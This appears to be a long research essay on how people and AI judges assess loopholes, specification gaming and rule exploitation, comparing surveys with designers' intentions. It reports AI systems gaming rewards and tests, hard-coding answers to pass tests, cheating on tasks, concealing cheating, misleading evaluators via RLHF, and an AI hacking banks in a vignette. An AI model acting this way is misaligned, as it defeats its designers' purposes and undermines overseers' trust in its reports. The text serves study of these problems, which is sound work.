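Critics and defenders disagree about what such results mean. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that supporters of these methods have no good reason to think the methods measure what they are supposed to. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) defends the models, objecting that the law professor Jonathan Choi, an earlier critic, showed how much their answers vary but not how often the final verdict changes. That objection to Choi's measure is fair, but Purushothama and colleagues did count verdicts and found that they changed often. *Generative Gap Filling* also points out that people can measure a model's uncertainty and decide when to distrust it. A judge could ask a question in nine ways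 and ignore the model if its answers conflict, but a lawyer could also try all nine and show the judge only the most helpful one.

Most of the 15 models were small or had little training beyond predicting text, and all of them are now old. In a follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) tested GPT-5 against newly collected human answers. When it reasoned before answering, GPT-5 was fairly consistent across different wordings, but it still didn't match people's judgements well. Greater consistency could make a model more misleading in court, because a judge who rephrases the question to check the answer will no longer see signs that it is unreliable. GPT-5 has several successors, which may match people better.

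In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on a different kind of legal question, which asks what quantity is reasonable. Their 25 questions included how many minutes a traffic stop should take and how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They asked about half of the people for a reasonable amount and the rest for an ideal one, and asked each model for a reasonable amount 20 times per question. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but they leaned towards the government and corporations, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents.

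The models' answers also varied less than people's did. This is a serious fault in a substitute for a survey, because courts often need to know how much people's answers vary. For example, if half the public thinks a canoe is not a vehicle but a model calls it one 20 times out of 20, a court relying on the model would not learn of the disagreement.

Models may also fail to match the overall level of people's answers. In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) repeated studies of lay judgement with simulated participants, including one with 127 of them, each given a detailed fictional background. He notes that a model may respond to a change in a story as people do, even if its "4" on a rating scale doesn't mean the same as a person's. A researcher could then use the model to learn which of two contract terms people would find fairer, but not whether they would find either one fair.

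## How people judge exploits by AI systems, and whether AI raters agree with people

In the loophole experiments described so far, respondents always judge a person. There seems to be no published experiment in which lay people judge an AI system that followed the wording of an instruction but knowingly defeated its purpose, and compare it with one that complied and one that refused. The closest evidence is indirect and concerns blame when AI systems do serious harm.

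### An AI that robs banks

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 British and American adults a story in which a user asks an AI system to make money, and the system does so by hacking bank accounts. On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. They also thought the AI was better placed to foresee the losses (68 versus 38).

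In two further experiments, the researchers varied how much the instruction specified and swapped the roles, so that in some versions an AI instructed a person. About 50 to 80 people judged each version.

| Who hacked the banks | Instruction | Blame for the hacker | Blame for the instructor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Make money by hacking banks | 47 | 87 |
| AI | Make money | 74 | 50 |
| Person | Make money by hacking banks | 87 | 57 |
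| Person | Make money | 94 | 26 |

People blamed a human hacker more than an AI that did the same thing, by 20 points when the hacker chose the method and by 40 when the instructor did. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), an earlier experiment about farming, also found that people blamed a robot less than they blamed a person or a company that made the same decision.

Following an explicit order reduced the AI's blame by 26 points but the person's by only 7. This matters for loopholes because someone who exploits one can also claim to have followed instructions. But people may have given the human hacker little credit for obeying because nobody has to obey an AI. Blame ratings for the human were also close to the top of the scale. The researchers recruited the role-swapped groups separately, and those participants were about seven years older on average, so some of the difference may come from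 who took part.

A more important difference between the story and a loophole is that the AI achieved the user's stated goal, since hacking banks does make money, but ignored a limit the user hadn't thought to mention. It also committed a serious crime. No version of the story had an AI do something harmless that defeated the user's purpose, and none had an AI refuse, so the ratings can't show whether people judge an AI's loophole more leniently than its defiance.

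### Who else gets the blame

Unlike a child who exploits a loophole, an AI system has a developer whom people can also blame. In a fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants thought the developer had contributed heavily to the losses. Adding the developer hardly changed their ratings of the AI but lowered those of the user. When the instruction was only to make money, just describing the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that acts, cut the user's blame from 50 to 28.

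In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants who mentioned an AI system's developer or user when explaining their judgement blamed the system less, which seems to conflict with the first of these results. But these participants chose whether to mention a developer, and people who already think of software as a tool may be more likely to do so. Carro and Lagnado, in contrast, told every participant about the developer.

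A survey about an AI exploit has to specify whose conduct respondents are judging. If the question is only whether "what happened" was acceptable, some will judge the system and others the company that released it.

### Intentions and outcomes

*How Humans Judge Machines*, a book about Americans' reactions to matched stories about people and machines, concludes that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* describes the underlying statistical pattern, in which judgements of machines get harsher as harm increases, whatever the apparent intention, while judgements of people depend on harm multiplied by perceived intention. People therefore forgive a human accident more readily than a mechanical one.

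If this is right, people should give an AI's loophole the same rating as its refusal. Suppose a manager with little time to read asks her assistant to get a report under ten pages, and the assistant shrinks the font. She has as much text to read as if the assistant had refused. Doubt about what a human assistant understood can make the act seem less intentional and so reduce the blame, but on this account intention doesn't affect how people judge a program.

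The bank story suggests that this principle is too simple. People blamed the AI much more when it decided to hack on its own than when the user ordered it to, although the losses were the same. They did not blame it any more in a version where it also chose the goal, seeking money to gain influence (73, compared with 74). So people care about what an AI system decided to do, but perhaps less about its reasons.

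### What should carry over

People's judgments about whether an action breaks the wording of an instruction probably depend little on who is acting. Whether a report in tiny type is "under ten pages", for example, depends on the report. If about a quarter of people say that a human assistant broke the instruction, a similar share should say the same of an AI.

The lighter penalty is harder to predict, because each proposed explanation works differently for software. In the model of loophole use described earlier, the penalty depends on how likely the observer thinks bad intent is. Many people expect computers to take words literally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with even odds that the assistant is cooperative, and that an uncooperative assistant, whether a person or a program, would shrink the font 20 per cent of the time. If a cooperative employee would do so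 by mistake 5 per cent of the time, the probability of bad intent is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 0.8. If a cooperative program would make that mistake 30 per cent of the time, the probability is only 0.4, so software could get more leniency than a person. That advantage should shrink as people get used to systems that understand them well.

However, the excuse is also less useful for software, because a manager who believes that her program misunderstood has a reason to stop using it, whereas an employee who says that he misunderstood may keep his job. It makes little sense to ask how much "trouble" a program will get into, so researchers would have to ask about something else, such as how annoyed the manager will be.

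People's amusement at children's loopholes may not extend to AI systems either. A child's loophole is funny partly because it is cheeky, and people who don't think a program can be cheeky may find the tiny font merely odd. Others may find it funnier because they expected a machine to be dull.

A refusal may also be less insulting from software, because a program that declines is a familiar nuisance rather than a challenge to the manager's authority. The manager also learns from a refusal that the report is still too long, whereas if the program shrinks the font, she can think the job is done until she opens the file. People might therefore judge an AI more harshly for exploiting a loophole than for refusing, although they expect the opposite for everyday requests between people.

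### An experiment to test this

The report story could test these predictions. The assistant would be either an employee or an AI agent, and would cut the text, shrink the font or openly refuse. Half of the loophole versions would include a note, written by the assistant while working, that shows it knew the manager wanted less to read. The note could be a message from the employee to a friend or a line in the AI's log. All participants would learn why the manager wanted a shorter report.

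| What drives judgements of the AI | Without the note | With the note |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about its intentions | Refusal judged worse | Little or no difference |
| Amusement | Refusal judged worse | Refusal still judged worse |
| Outcomes alone | No difference | No difference |
| Annoyance at hidden failure | Loophole judged worse | Loophole judged worse, perhaps by more |

Different groups should say whether the assistant followed the instruction, whether its conduct was acceptable, how annoyed the manager would be and whether she would approve. The researchers should also ask how funny the act was and, separately, about the developer. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines*, Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo (2022) varied how capable a machine seemed of planning and acting, and of feeling. The researchers could do the same. If doubt about a machine's intentions affects people's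 judgments, exploiting a loophole should look more deliberate when the machine seems able to plan.

Parece and colleagues' comparison of everyday and moral stories gives a rough idea of the sample needed. With 360 participants, they estimated the change in the gap between loopholes and defiance with a standard error of 0.26 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The gap for everyday stories was 1.14 points. If it disappeared for AI, a study that precise would almost certainly detect the change. If it only halved, the study would miss the change about 40 per cent of the time. Using the same stories for both kinds of assistant should improve precision, but one story would not be enough.

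### Models that exploit loopholes

Researchers have studied how language models use loopholes more than how people judge that use. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior in Humans* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) found that many models, like adults, rated loopholes as causing less trouble and upset than defiance, but only GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 could invent loopholes. In the version of the research that compared models with children, even the better models produced only about the same proportion of loopholes as the youngest children. Most of the models' other suggestions involved hiding, pretending or some other deceit.

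Models from 2023 also largely failed to identify what people find funny about loopholes. They still gave the lighter penalty, so a model can predict people's leniency without identifying the humour. This doesn't show why people are lenient, since a model can learn from text how angry parents get without having any reaction of its own.

Choi and colleagues tested whether models would exploit a loophole when following an instruction conflicted with a goal. They first instructed each model to keep as many objects as it could, but also to comply with requests. A user then asked for "some" of the objects. Llama-3.1-70B gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, although it always answered correctly that the user wanted more than one. Gemini 2.0 Flash behaved similarly. Others, including most of the Qwen models, usually gave more than one.

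The models that gave one object did so whether they had 10 or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive. Choi and colleagues expected people to be more generous when they would lose little by it, though they did not test this. They also gave the models 36 stories that Bridgers and colleagues had written for people. In one, someone asks a worker to put "some paper" in the printer, and the loophole is to add a single sheet. People exploit loopholes more often with equals and superiors than with subordinates, but the models showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

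Some of the other results fit the definition of a loophole less well. In the tax task, a model counted as exploiting the ambiguous rule if it chose the reading that gave the lower rate. But when asked what the government would prefer, Llama-3.1-70B chose the higher tax only 7 per cent of the time. Several models reasoned that high rates discourage economic activity. A model that thinks the government wants it to pay less isn't knowingly defeating the government's purpose. In a matching card game, nearly all the larger models correctly said that their opponent would want them to score fewer points. But an opponent's wishes aren't the purpose of the rules, and a player who reads an ambiguous rule in their favour may be doing what the game's author expected.

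Even the experiment with "some" doesn't settle whose purpose counts. Someone else had told the model to keep as many rings as possible, so it gave only one to a user who wanted several, which served that person's purpose but defeated the user's. Lay respondents who learned about both instructions might blame the person who told the model to keep the rings, just as people blamed a user who ordered an AI to hack banks.

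More recent systems don't need to be asked to look for loopholes. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated real regulations as they stood before their loopholes were closed. Models trained for reward in these simulations exploited loopholes unprompted. When the researchers patched the rules, the models moved on to subtler loopholes that were harder to detect. The finding that models can't come up with loopholes is therefore out of date. But some of this behaviour may be only specification gaming, if the models had no idea what the lawmakers wanted.

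*CheatBench* (2026) measured how often nine AI agents cheated on tasks. Overall rates ranged from 11.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 per cent for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it. In one episode, Claude Opus 5 opened a colleague's designs immediately after stating that it should not read them. That statement is much like the note in the proposed experiment, and people who read it would have little reason to think the agent had misunderstood. The rates depend on the researchers' definition of cheating, which lay people might not share.

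### Models as judges of rule-breaking

If models gave the same verdicts as people, researchers could use them to screen thousands of AI exploits, too many for a survey to cover. Evidence from ordinary rules offers some support for this. Nunes and colleagues found that all the models' judgments depended on both a rule's wording and its purpose, including in stories written after the first models' training data ended. They also compared average ratings from each of four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with those of the 115 people across 32 kinds of case. The typical correlation was about 0.91, and the lowest was 0.78.

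A correlation of 0.91 is weaker evidence of agreement about loopholes than it sounds. In half of the cases, a rule's wording and purpose are either both broken or both respected, so almost any sensible rater will agree with people. Engelmann and colleagues' human participants found violations in 95 per cent of answers when both were broken, 65 per cent when only the wording was, 26 per cent when only the purpose was, and 4 per cent when neither was. A rater that judged by wording alone would give 100, 100, 0 and 0 per cent. Its answers would have a correlation of 0.93 with the participants', although it would never call a loophole a violation.

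Purpose affected the judgments of the models that Nunes and colleagues tested, but by different amounts. In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro classified defeating a rule's purpose without breaking its wording as a violation 46 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on whether the instructions mentioned time pressure. Claude 3 Opus did so 18 to 24 per cent of the time. A researcher who counted violations with Gemini could therefore get twice as many as one who used Claude. Both models are old, but newer ones may also differ, and an average correlation wouldn't show the difference.

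The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the standard deviation of ratings for a given case was 1.16 points for people and 0.57 to 0.70 for the models on a seven-point scale, even after the researchers tuned each model's randomness setting to match people as closely as possible.

Extra thinking makes people rely more on wording. It made no detectable difference for most of the models, but it led GPT-oss and Claude Sonnet 5 to rely more on purpose.

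Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, found a much larger difference between models and people. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six vignette experiments covering about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the case. When told to follow the law or to do justice, the models mostly ignored the other consideration. They were somewhat less rigid when asked to predict what a judge would decide, but still far more rigid than people. In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), GPT likewise decided cases more like law students than like professional judges.

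These results are consistent with the finding that models consider purpose, because a rule's purpose is part of what its author wanted, whereas justice may require ignoring the author. But the results suggest that the standard named in the question affects models' answers more than people's. People's sense of fairness influences their answers about the law, while a model may judge fairness and law separately. For loopholes, a model asked whether an AI agent "followed the instruction" and one asked whether its conduct was "acceptable" could therefore disagree more than two groups of people would.

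### One rule or fifty-seven

Purushothama and colleagues found with insurance claims that the form of a question can change how a model reads a legal text. A model's verdict on one rule can also change when it judges other rules at the same time. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six models to judge 500 exchanges between users and AI systems against 57 rules, simplified from those that OpenAI publishes for its own models. Each model applied every rule separately, and also applied all the rules together in one answer.

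The models found fewer violations of a rule when they saw it with the other rules than when they saw it alone. Depending on the model, the verdicts changed significantly for 65 to 79 per cent of the rules, and almost always became more lenient. For example, a user asked whether it was safe to give melatonin to a 10-year-old, and an AI system said it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this response broke a rule against giving regulated advice when it saw that rule alone, but found no violation when it saw the full set.

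The affected rules include the one most relevant to loopholes, which requires an AI system to respect the letter and spirit of instructions. Another requires it to stay within an agreed scope of autonomy. A company that gives a judge its whole rulebook could therefore miss exploits that the same judge would report if given only the relevant rule.

Liao and colleagues called a judge inconsistent about an exchange if its verdict on the whole set of rules didn't match its separate verdicts on each rule, counting a violation of any one rule as a violation of the set. Judges were inconsistent about roughly 10 to 30 per cent of exchanges with two rules, and 40 to 80 per cent with all 57. Some of the increase could come from accumulated mistakes. If a judge wrongly finds a violation in 1 per cent of separate checks, and the mistakes are independent, it will wrongly find at least one in 57 checks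 about 44 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁷). But accumulation can't explain why verdicts on individual rules also became more lenient. The models' overall verdicts almost always matched the rule-by-rule verdicts they gave in the same response, so the inconsistency didn't come from failing to combine their own answers correctly.

Making the judges go through every rule in turn helped three models and made two worse. Training one model to match its separate verdicts reduced the inconsistency substantially. But consistency alone doesn't make a judge accurate, since a judge that never found a violation would be perfectly consistent. The lenient verdicts may be better in some cases, because lawyers also read a rule in light of those around it, and a rule about being thorough can reasonably soften one about being concise. Researchers could test which verdicts are closer to people's by showing one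 group of people a single rule, such as the one about letter and spirit, showing another group the same rule among many, and asking both about the same exchanges.

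## Whether a survey can stand in for the designer's endorsement

Suppose a company's AI agents found ten thousand odd solutions last month, and the company wants to know which were exploits. Under the designer-endorsement test, it should describe each solution to the designer and ask whether they approve. But the designer doesn't have time to answer ten thousand questions, and may have left the company. Ordinary people give fairly predictable verdicts on loopholes, so the company might survey them instead and accept the majority verdict.

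The argument for using a survey as a proxy (a measure that replaces the one you really want) has four premises:

1. Respondents can work out what the designer wanted.
2. They report that when they answer the question, and not their view of the wording, the harm or the expected penalty.
3. Their own values and interests don't shift their answers.
4. They know enough about the task to understand what the system did.

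If all of these are true, most respondents should give the answer that the designer would have given.

The premises don't have to hold for everyone, as long as most respondents don't share the same error. Suppose each respondent has a 60 per cent chance of matching the designer's verdict, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of 101 respondents will then match it about 98 per cent of the time, because most of the mistakes cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785. But if a misleading question lowers each person's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will match the designer only about 2 per cent of the time, and surveying more people will lower that figure further.

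### Testing the premises

People are good at working out what someone wants in a familiar setting. Even four-year-olds seem to understand that a mother who doesn't want to see anything on the floor wants a tidy room. Designers' aims are often less familiar, and respondents who are told the aim don't always rely on it. In Garcia and colleagues' study of disabled parking, some people seemed to infer the law's purpose from its wording even after hearing why it was made.

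In the same study, people's answers depended heavily on the question. Most thought that an able-bodied driver who took a disabled space had defeated the law's purpose, but few called it illegal. A company that asked about legality would have recorded approval of something that most respondents knew the law's author didn't want. Balagopalan and colleagues got a different number of violations when they asked people to judge whether a rule had been broken than when they asked them to describe the features it named. No published loophole experiment seems to have asked whether the rule's author would approve, so nobody has tested the argument's conclusion directly.

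Respondents' values and interests also affect their answers, at least when they give their own verdicts. Austrian tax officials considered every way of saving tax less fair than other people did. In moral stories, people expected using a loophole to get someone into almost as much trouble as defiance, so they may judge an AI exploit by how wrong it looks, regardless of what its designer wanted. Asking respondents to predict the designer's view should reduce this influence, since people can predict views they don't share. But it may not eliminate the influence, because in Katz and Zamir's experiments, participants' sense of justice affected their decisions even when the researchers told them to follow the law.

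Specialists understand a technical task better than the general public does, but their training can also bias them. Hannikainen found, for example, that legal experts relied more heavily on wording.

### A boat that never finished the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game. Players score by hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect progress towards finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20 per cent more on average than human players. This was specification gaming rather than loophole exploitation in the full sense, since nothing suggests that the agent represented what OpenAI wanted.

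Respondents should easily work out the aim. OpenAI described finishing quickly as the goal "as understood by most humans", and suggested training agents on human demonstrations because the vast majority of people would try to complete the course. The majority verdict would still depend on the question asked. Nobody appears to have run this survey, so the answers below are guesses.

| Question | Likely majority | Reason |
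|---|---|---|
| Did the boat break the rules of the game? | No | The game allows circling and awards points for it |
| Did it do anything wrong? | No | It hurt nobody |
| Will its designers be angry? | No | The result is funny and cost them little |
| Did it play well? | Yes from the score, no from the video | The score is excellent and the racing is terrible |
| Did it do what its designers wanted? | No | They wanted it to race |

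A researcher who asked any of the first three questions would probably record the behaviour as acceptable, although OpenAI published it as an example of a faulty reward. OpenAI called the behaviour harmless and amusing in a video game, so respondents would have been right to predict little anger but wrong to infer that OpenAI approved.

"Would the designers approve?" is a better question, but people can't answer it from the video alone. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark that measured how well learning systems do at racing games. Someone who knows this will say that the designers wouldn't approve, because the score had stopped measuring racing, while someone who believes that the researchers only wanted to see how high a score an agent could reach will say that they would, and would be right if that had been the goal.

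Respondents could also disagree about what the targets are for. Google DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, one that designers add along the way to make a task easier to learn. A respondent who sees the targets as hints about the route will think the boat failed. A keen player of arcade games, where a high score is often the only goal, may think it found the best strategy.

### Code that only passes its tests

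Almost anyone can tell whether a boat is racing or going in circles, but fewer people can read a computer program. Suppose a designer wants a program that identifies leap years. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The designer tests the program on 2000, 2023 and 2024. Here is how three possible programs would do.

| Program | The three tests | 2028 | 2100 |
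|---|---|---|---|
| Says yes to 2000 and 2024, and no to every other year | Passes all | Wrong | Right |
| Says yes to every year divisible by 4 | Passes all | Right | Wrong |
| Applies the full rule | Passes all | Right | Right |

The program with the list of two years special-cases its tests by storing the answers instead of computing them. Its designer would call that an exploit, but would probably see "divisible by 4" as an honest mistake. Respondents who see only the test results can't tell the three programs apart. If they also see the answers for 2100, they may condemn the "divisible by 4" program instead, because it gets that year wrong and the list happens to get it right.

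Most people could follow this example once someone had explained it, but real programs need more explanation. *Countdown-Code* (2026) printed examples of open cheating without comment because the researchers considered them self-explanatory. They added a note to each solution that merely fitted the visible tests, explaining why it didn't solve the general problem.

Even people who can write their own tests may miss the flaw. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that some incorrect programs passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote for them. The evaluators put more effort into testing these programs and were more misled by the results. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to predict the tests people write. If so, a hundred evaluators would tend to make the same mistake, and most would be confident in it.

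Raters who know what to look for do much better. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled a large collection of coding attempts for hard-coded answers, special-casing and similar shortcuts. When people checked 305 of the attempts with help from an AI system, they agreed with the labels 97 per cent of the time. But the researchers had already defined the designer's objective as a general solution that also passes hidden tests. They had to do so because their prompts openly allowed shortcuts, and one made passing the visible tests the only goal. A respondent who saw only that prompt could reasonably say that the model had followed its instructions.

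Even a respondent who fully understands a program may not know whether the designer would endorse it. In 150 of the attempts that Jiang and colleagues collected, the program contained a shortcut but still passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these resembled a program that applies the full leap-year rule but also has a separate list of answers for 2000, 2023 and 2024. One designer might ignore the list as clutter, while another might stop trusting the agent that wrote it.

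Researchers could help respondents by telling them that a program fails on other inputs and that its designer wanted a general solution. Most respondents would then reject the program, but the researchers would have given them almost all of the answer.

### Measuring agreement with the designer

A company can find out how well a survey works by putting a sample of cases to both the designer and the respondents. Suppose it chooses 100 cases. The designer rejects 40, a majority of respondents rejects 40, and 28 of these are the same cases. (All of these numbers are invented.)

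| | Designer rejects | Designer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority rejects | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| Majority approves | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The two verdicts match in 28 + 48 = 76 cases, so the raw agreement is 76 per cent. That sounds good, but a survey that approved of everything would reach 60 per cent without detecting a single exploit. Researchers often correct for lucky matches with Cohen's kappa, which *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes as adjusting for the agreement expected from how often each rater uses each label:

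kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the designer and the majority each rejected 40 per cent of cases at random, they would both reject 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4) and both approve 36 per cent (0.6 × 0.6), so chance agreement is 52 per cent. The observed agreement is 76 per cent, which gives a kappa of (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. With only 100 cases, the true kappa could plausibly be from about 0.33 to 0.67.

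Informed raters in related studies have scored above 0.5. Three software engineers who checked coding attempts for *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) reached 0.82, though they rejected more examples in subjective categories. The labels that Jiang and colleagues checked reached 0.94. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, a language model and a person agreed 87.3 per cent of the time about whether coding agents had concealed their cheating, but kappa was only 0.699. The person found concealment in only 24 per cent of cases, so the two would often have agreed by chance that there was none.

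An overall kappa of 0.5 can also hide worse-than-chance agreement on the hard cases. Suppose 60 of the 100 cases are easy, because the system either did exactly what the designer wanted or plainly failed, and the verdicts match on all of them. All 24 disagreements then fall among the other 40 cases, where the verdicts match on only 16, or 40 per cent. If the designer and the majority each reject half of these hard cases, chance agreement is 50 per cent and kappa is −0.2, so the company would match the designer more often by tossing a coin. It should therefore report agreement separately for the cases where wording and purpose conflict, since those are the ones it needed the survey for.

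### What the disagreements could mean

In the 12 cases where only the designer objects, respondents may have judged the wording and found nothing wrong, missed a technical flaw, or understood the designer's aim and not cared about it. The company can test which of these happened by asking new respondents what the designer wanted and explaining the flaw to half of them. If the explanation changes their verdict, the original respondents had missed the flaw.

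In the 12 cases where only respondents object, the system may have harmlessly violated the wording of an instruction, or found a solution that looked strange but worked. Respondents may also have noticed a harm to other people that the designer overlooked or didn't mind, which would make the survey a poor proxy for the designer's view.

The designer's recorded verdicts may also be wrong. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* reports that 24 of the 50 tasks in a test of AI customer-service agents have known problems, such as incorrect answer keys and contradictory policies. An agent or respondent who disagreed with those answers might well have been right. A company should therefore show its designer the reasons for each disagreement before counting it against the survey.

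Designers can be inconsistent too. If a designer reverses 10 of 100 verdicts when asked again a month later, no survey can be expected to match them every time. This is a real concern because loopholes are hard to judge. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, two annotators decided whether a strategy exploited a weakness that a particular amendment had closed, and they agreed on only 83 of 100 pairs. A third person settled the rest. A language model then matched the settled answers in 93 of the 100 pairs (kappa 0.86).

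### What affected people would accept

The simplest argument for surveys is that few designers could judge every case, even if they were willing to. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI compared public views with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People who knew what the document was supposed to mean took part in the final review, but they could not have checked the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the research needed.

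The study is also the closest real comparison between a public's preferences and a designer's rules. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible responses to each of several prompts, and OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a language model applying the Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI counted pairs of responses, chance agreement would be 50 per cent and the equivalent kappa would be 0.6. OpenAI had chosen prompts where the best response was a matter of opinion, so agreement on ordinary requests might be higher.

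But participants ranked the responses by their own preferences and did not try to predict OpenAI's. As the premise about values would lead us to expect, the disagreements were concentrated in subjects where people's values differ: political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Participants also judged each prompt in isolation, while OpenAI's reviewers considered wider risks, such as whether a more permissive rule would let people use the model for large-scale manipulation. A person could prefer the permissive response to one prompt and still reject the general rule after hearing about that risk.

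Surveys can also expose a designer's blind spots. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then used the results to train a language model. The public's principles included being adaptable and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic's own constitution for its models encouraged fair treatment but had no specific focus on accessibility. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than an otherwise identical model trained on Anthropic's, and the researchers suggest that the emphasis on accessibility may explain the especially large reduction in disability bias.

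Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Removing duplicates, nonsense and other unsuitable statements left 275. The researchers used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If 95 per cent of the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.67. If 87 per cent of each group agree with another statement, it has the same overall support but scores 0.76. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have made it into the constitution.

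*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection, because a large group can't outvote a smaller one that strongly disagrees. But it protects only groups that the voting patterns reveal. A few dozen blind participants scattered across both groups could all oppose a principle without changing its score much.

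Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* quotes the invitation that participants saw: "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants were therefore choosing the rules they wanted, not interpreting what Anthropic had meant by its existing ones. Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution and Anthropic's shared about half of their concepts. That would be worrying if the survey were meant to predict the designer's view, but the project's premise was that developers should not decide alone, so such differences were the reason to ask the public. The result also doesn't mean that the public rejected the other half of Anthropic's principles, since people may support a principle that they didn't think to propose.

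The same distinction applies when people judge an exploit. Suppose a delivery robot learns to save time by cutting through a school playground. Its designer wanted quick deliveries and approves, but most parents object. They object because the robot is driving among their children, not because they misunderstand what the designer wants, and their objection would be just as strong if they had correctly predicted the designer's approval. The company should record both the designer's approval and the parents' objection, and not let either replace the other.

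Stakeholders also need some knowledge to take part, which can exclude people with a claim to be consulted. In pilots, Huang and colleagues got confused and irrelevant statements from people who knew nothing about generative AI, so they admitted only those who had read about it and discussed it with family or friends. This screening made the answers more useful but left out people whom such systems may still affect.

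### When the rule-maker changes the rule

A designer or lawmaker who dislikes a loophole can close it, so later amendments are another proxy for disapproval, this time from the rule-maker instead of the public. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* uses this proxy. For 32 sets of real rules, the researchers checked whether a model trained on the older versions found strategies that exploited weaknesses later fixed by amendments. On average, the model rediscovered 61 per cent of those weaknesses.

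An amendment has an advantage over a survey answer because it takes the rule-maker some effort to make. But it comes late, and only for loopholes that someone noticed. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, 12.8 per cent of the model's strategies matched no amendment. Each of these may be a loophole that nobody has closed yet, a practice the rule-maker accepts, or a strategy that doesn't work outside the simulation, and the absence of an amendment doesn't show which. Lawmakers may also object to a practice but fail to agree on a law against it. For the pharmaceutical rules, some of the fixes corresponding to the model's strategies were still only proposals in Congress in 2026.

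An amendment does not always show that its author disapproved of what people did under the old rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company revises its rules as it learns about users' needs and as models gain new capabilities. A new rule may also come from a different government, or settle a question the original author never considered.

A benchmark for airline customer service shows how hard amendments can be to interpret. Its policy forbids changing the flights on a basic economy ticket but lets any customer change cabin, so an AI agent can upgrade the customer first and then change the flights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls this solution "insightful (and legitimate)", although the benchmark scored it as a failure because the expected response was a refusal. The company adds that cleverly getting around a constraint could count as reward hacking in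 other contexts. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* quotes Anthropic's safety report, which describes such solutions as loopholes that follow the letter of the policy, and asks whom the model is supposed to be aligned to. The airline, the customer, the benchmark's designers and the model's developer could each judge the solution differently.

Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the benchmark's maintainers later changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks but not the policy. In one revised task, the customer asks for the upgrade and then the new flight, and the agent should agree. In another, the customer refuses any upgrade, and the agent should leave the booking alone. Cao concludes that the maintainers took opposite positions on the same clause. But the two customers want different things, and both outcomes follow from Cao's own suggested rule that agents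 should propose the upgrade only if the customer asks for it. The revisions don't show whether the maintainers would approve of an agent that suggests the upgrade unprompted, as Claude did.

They reversed themselves more clearly about a customer with a delayed flight. The policy lets an agent offer a certificate "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". The original answer required a certificate for someone who hadn't changed or cancelled anything, and the revised answer forbids one. Cao points out that the original annotator and the later maintainers must have read the clause in opposite ways. The amendment is evidence of what the people now in charge want, but not that the original author wanted the same. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* says the company revised the tasks to fix incorrect answers and ambiguities. It also says that outsiders contributed many of the changes,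 including several from Anthropic, whose models the benchmark tests.

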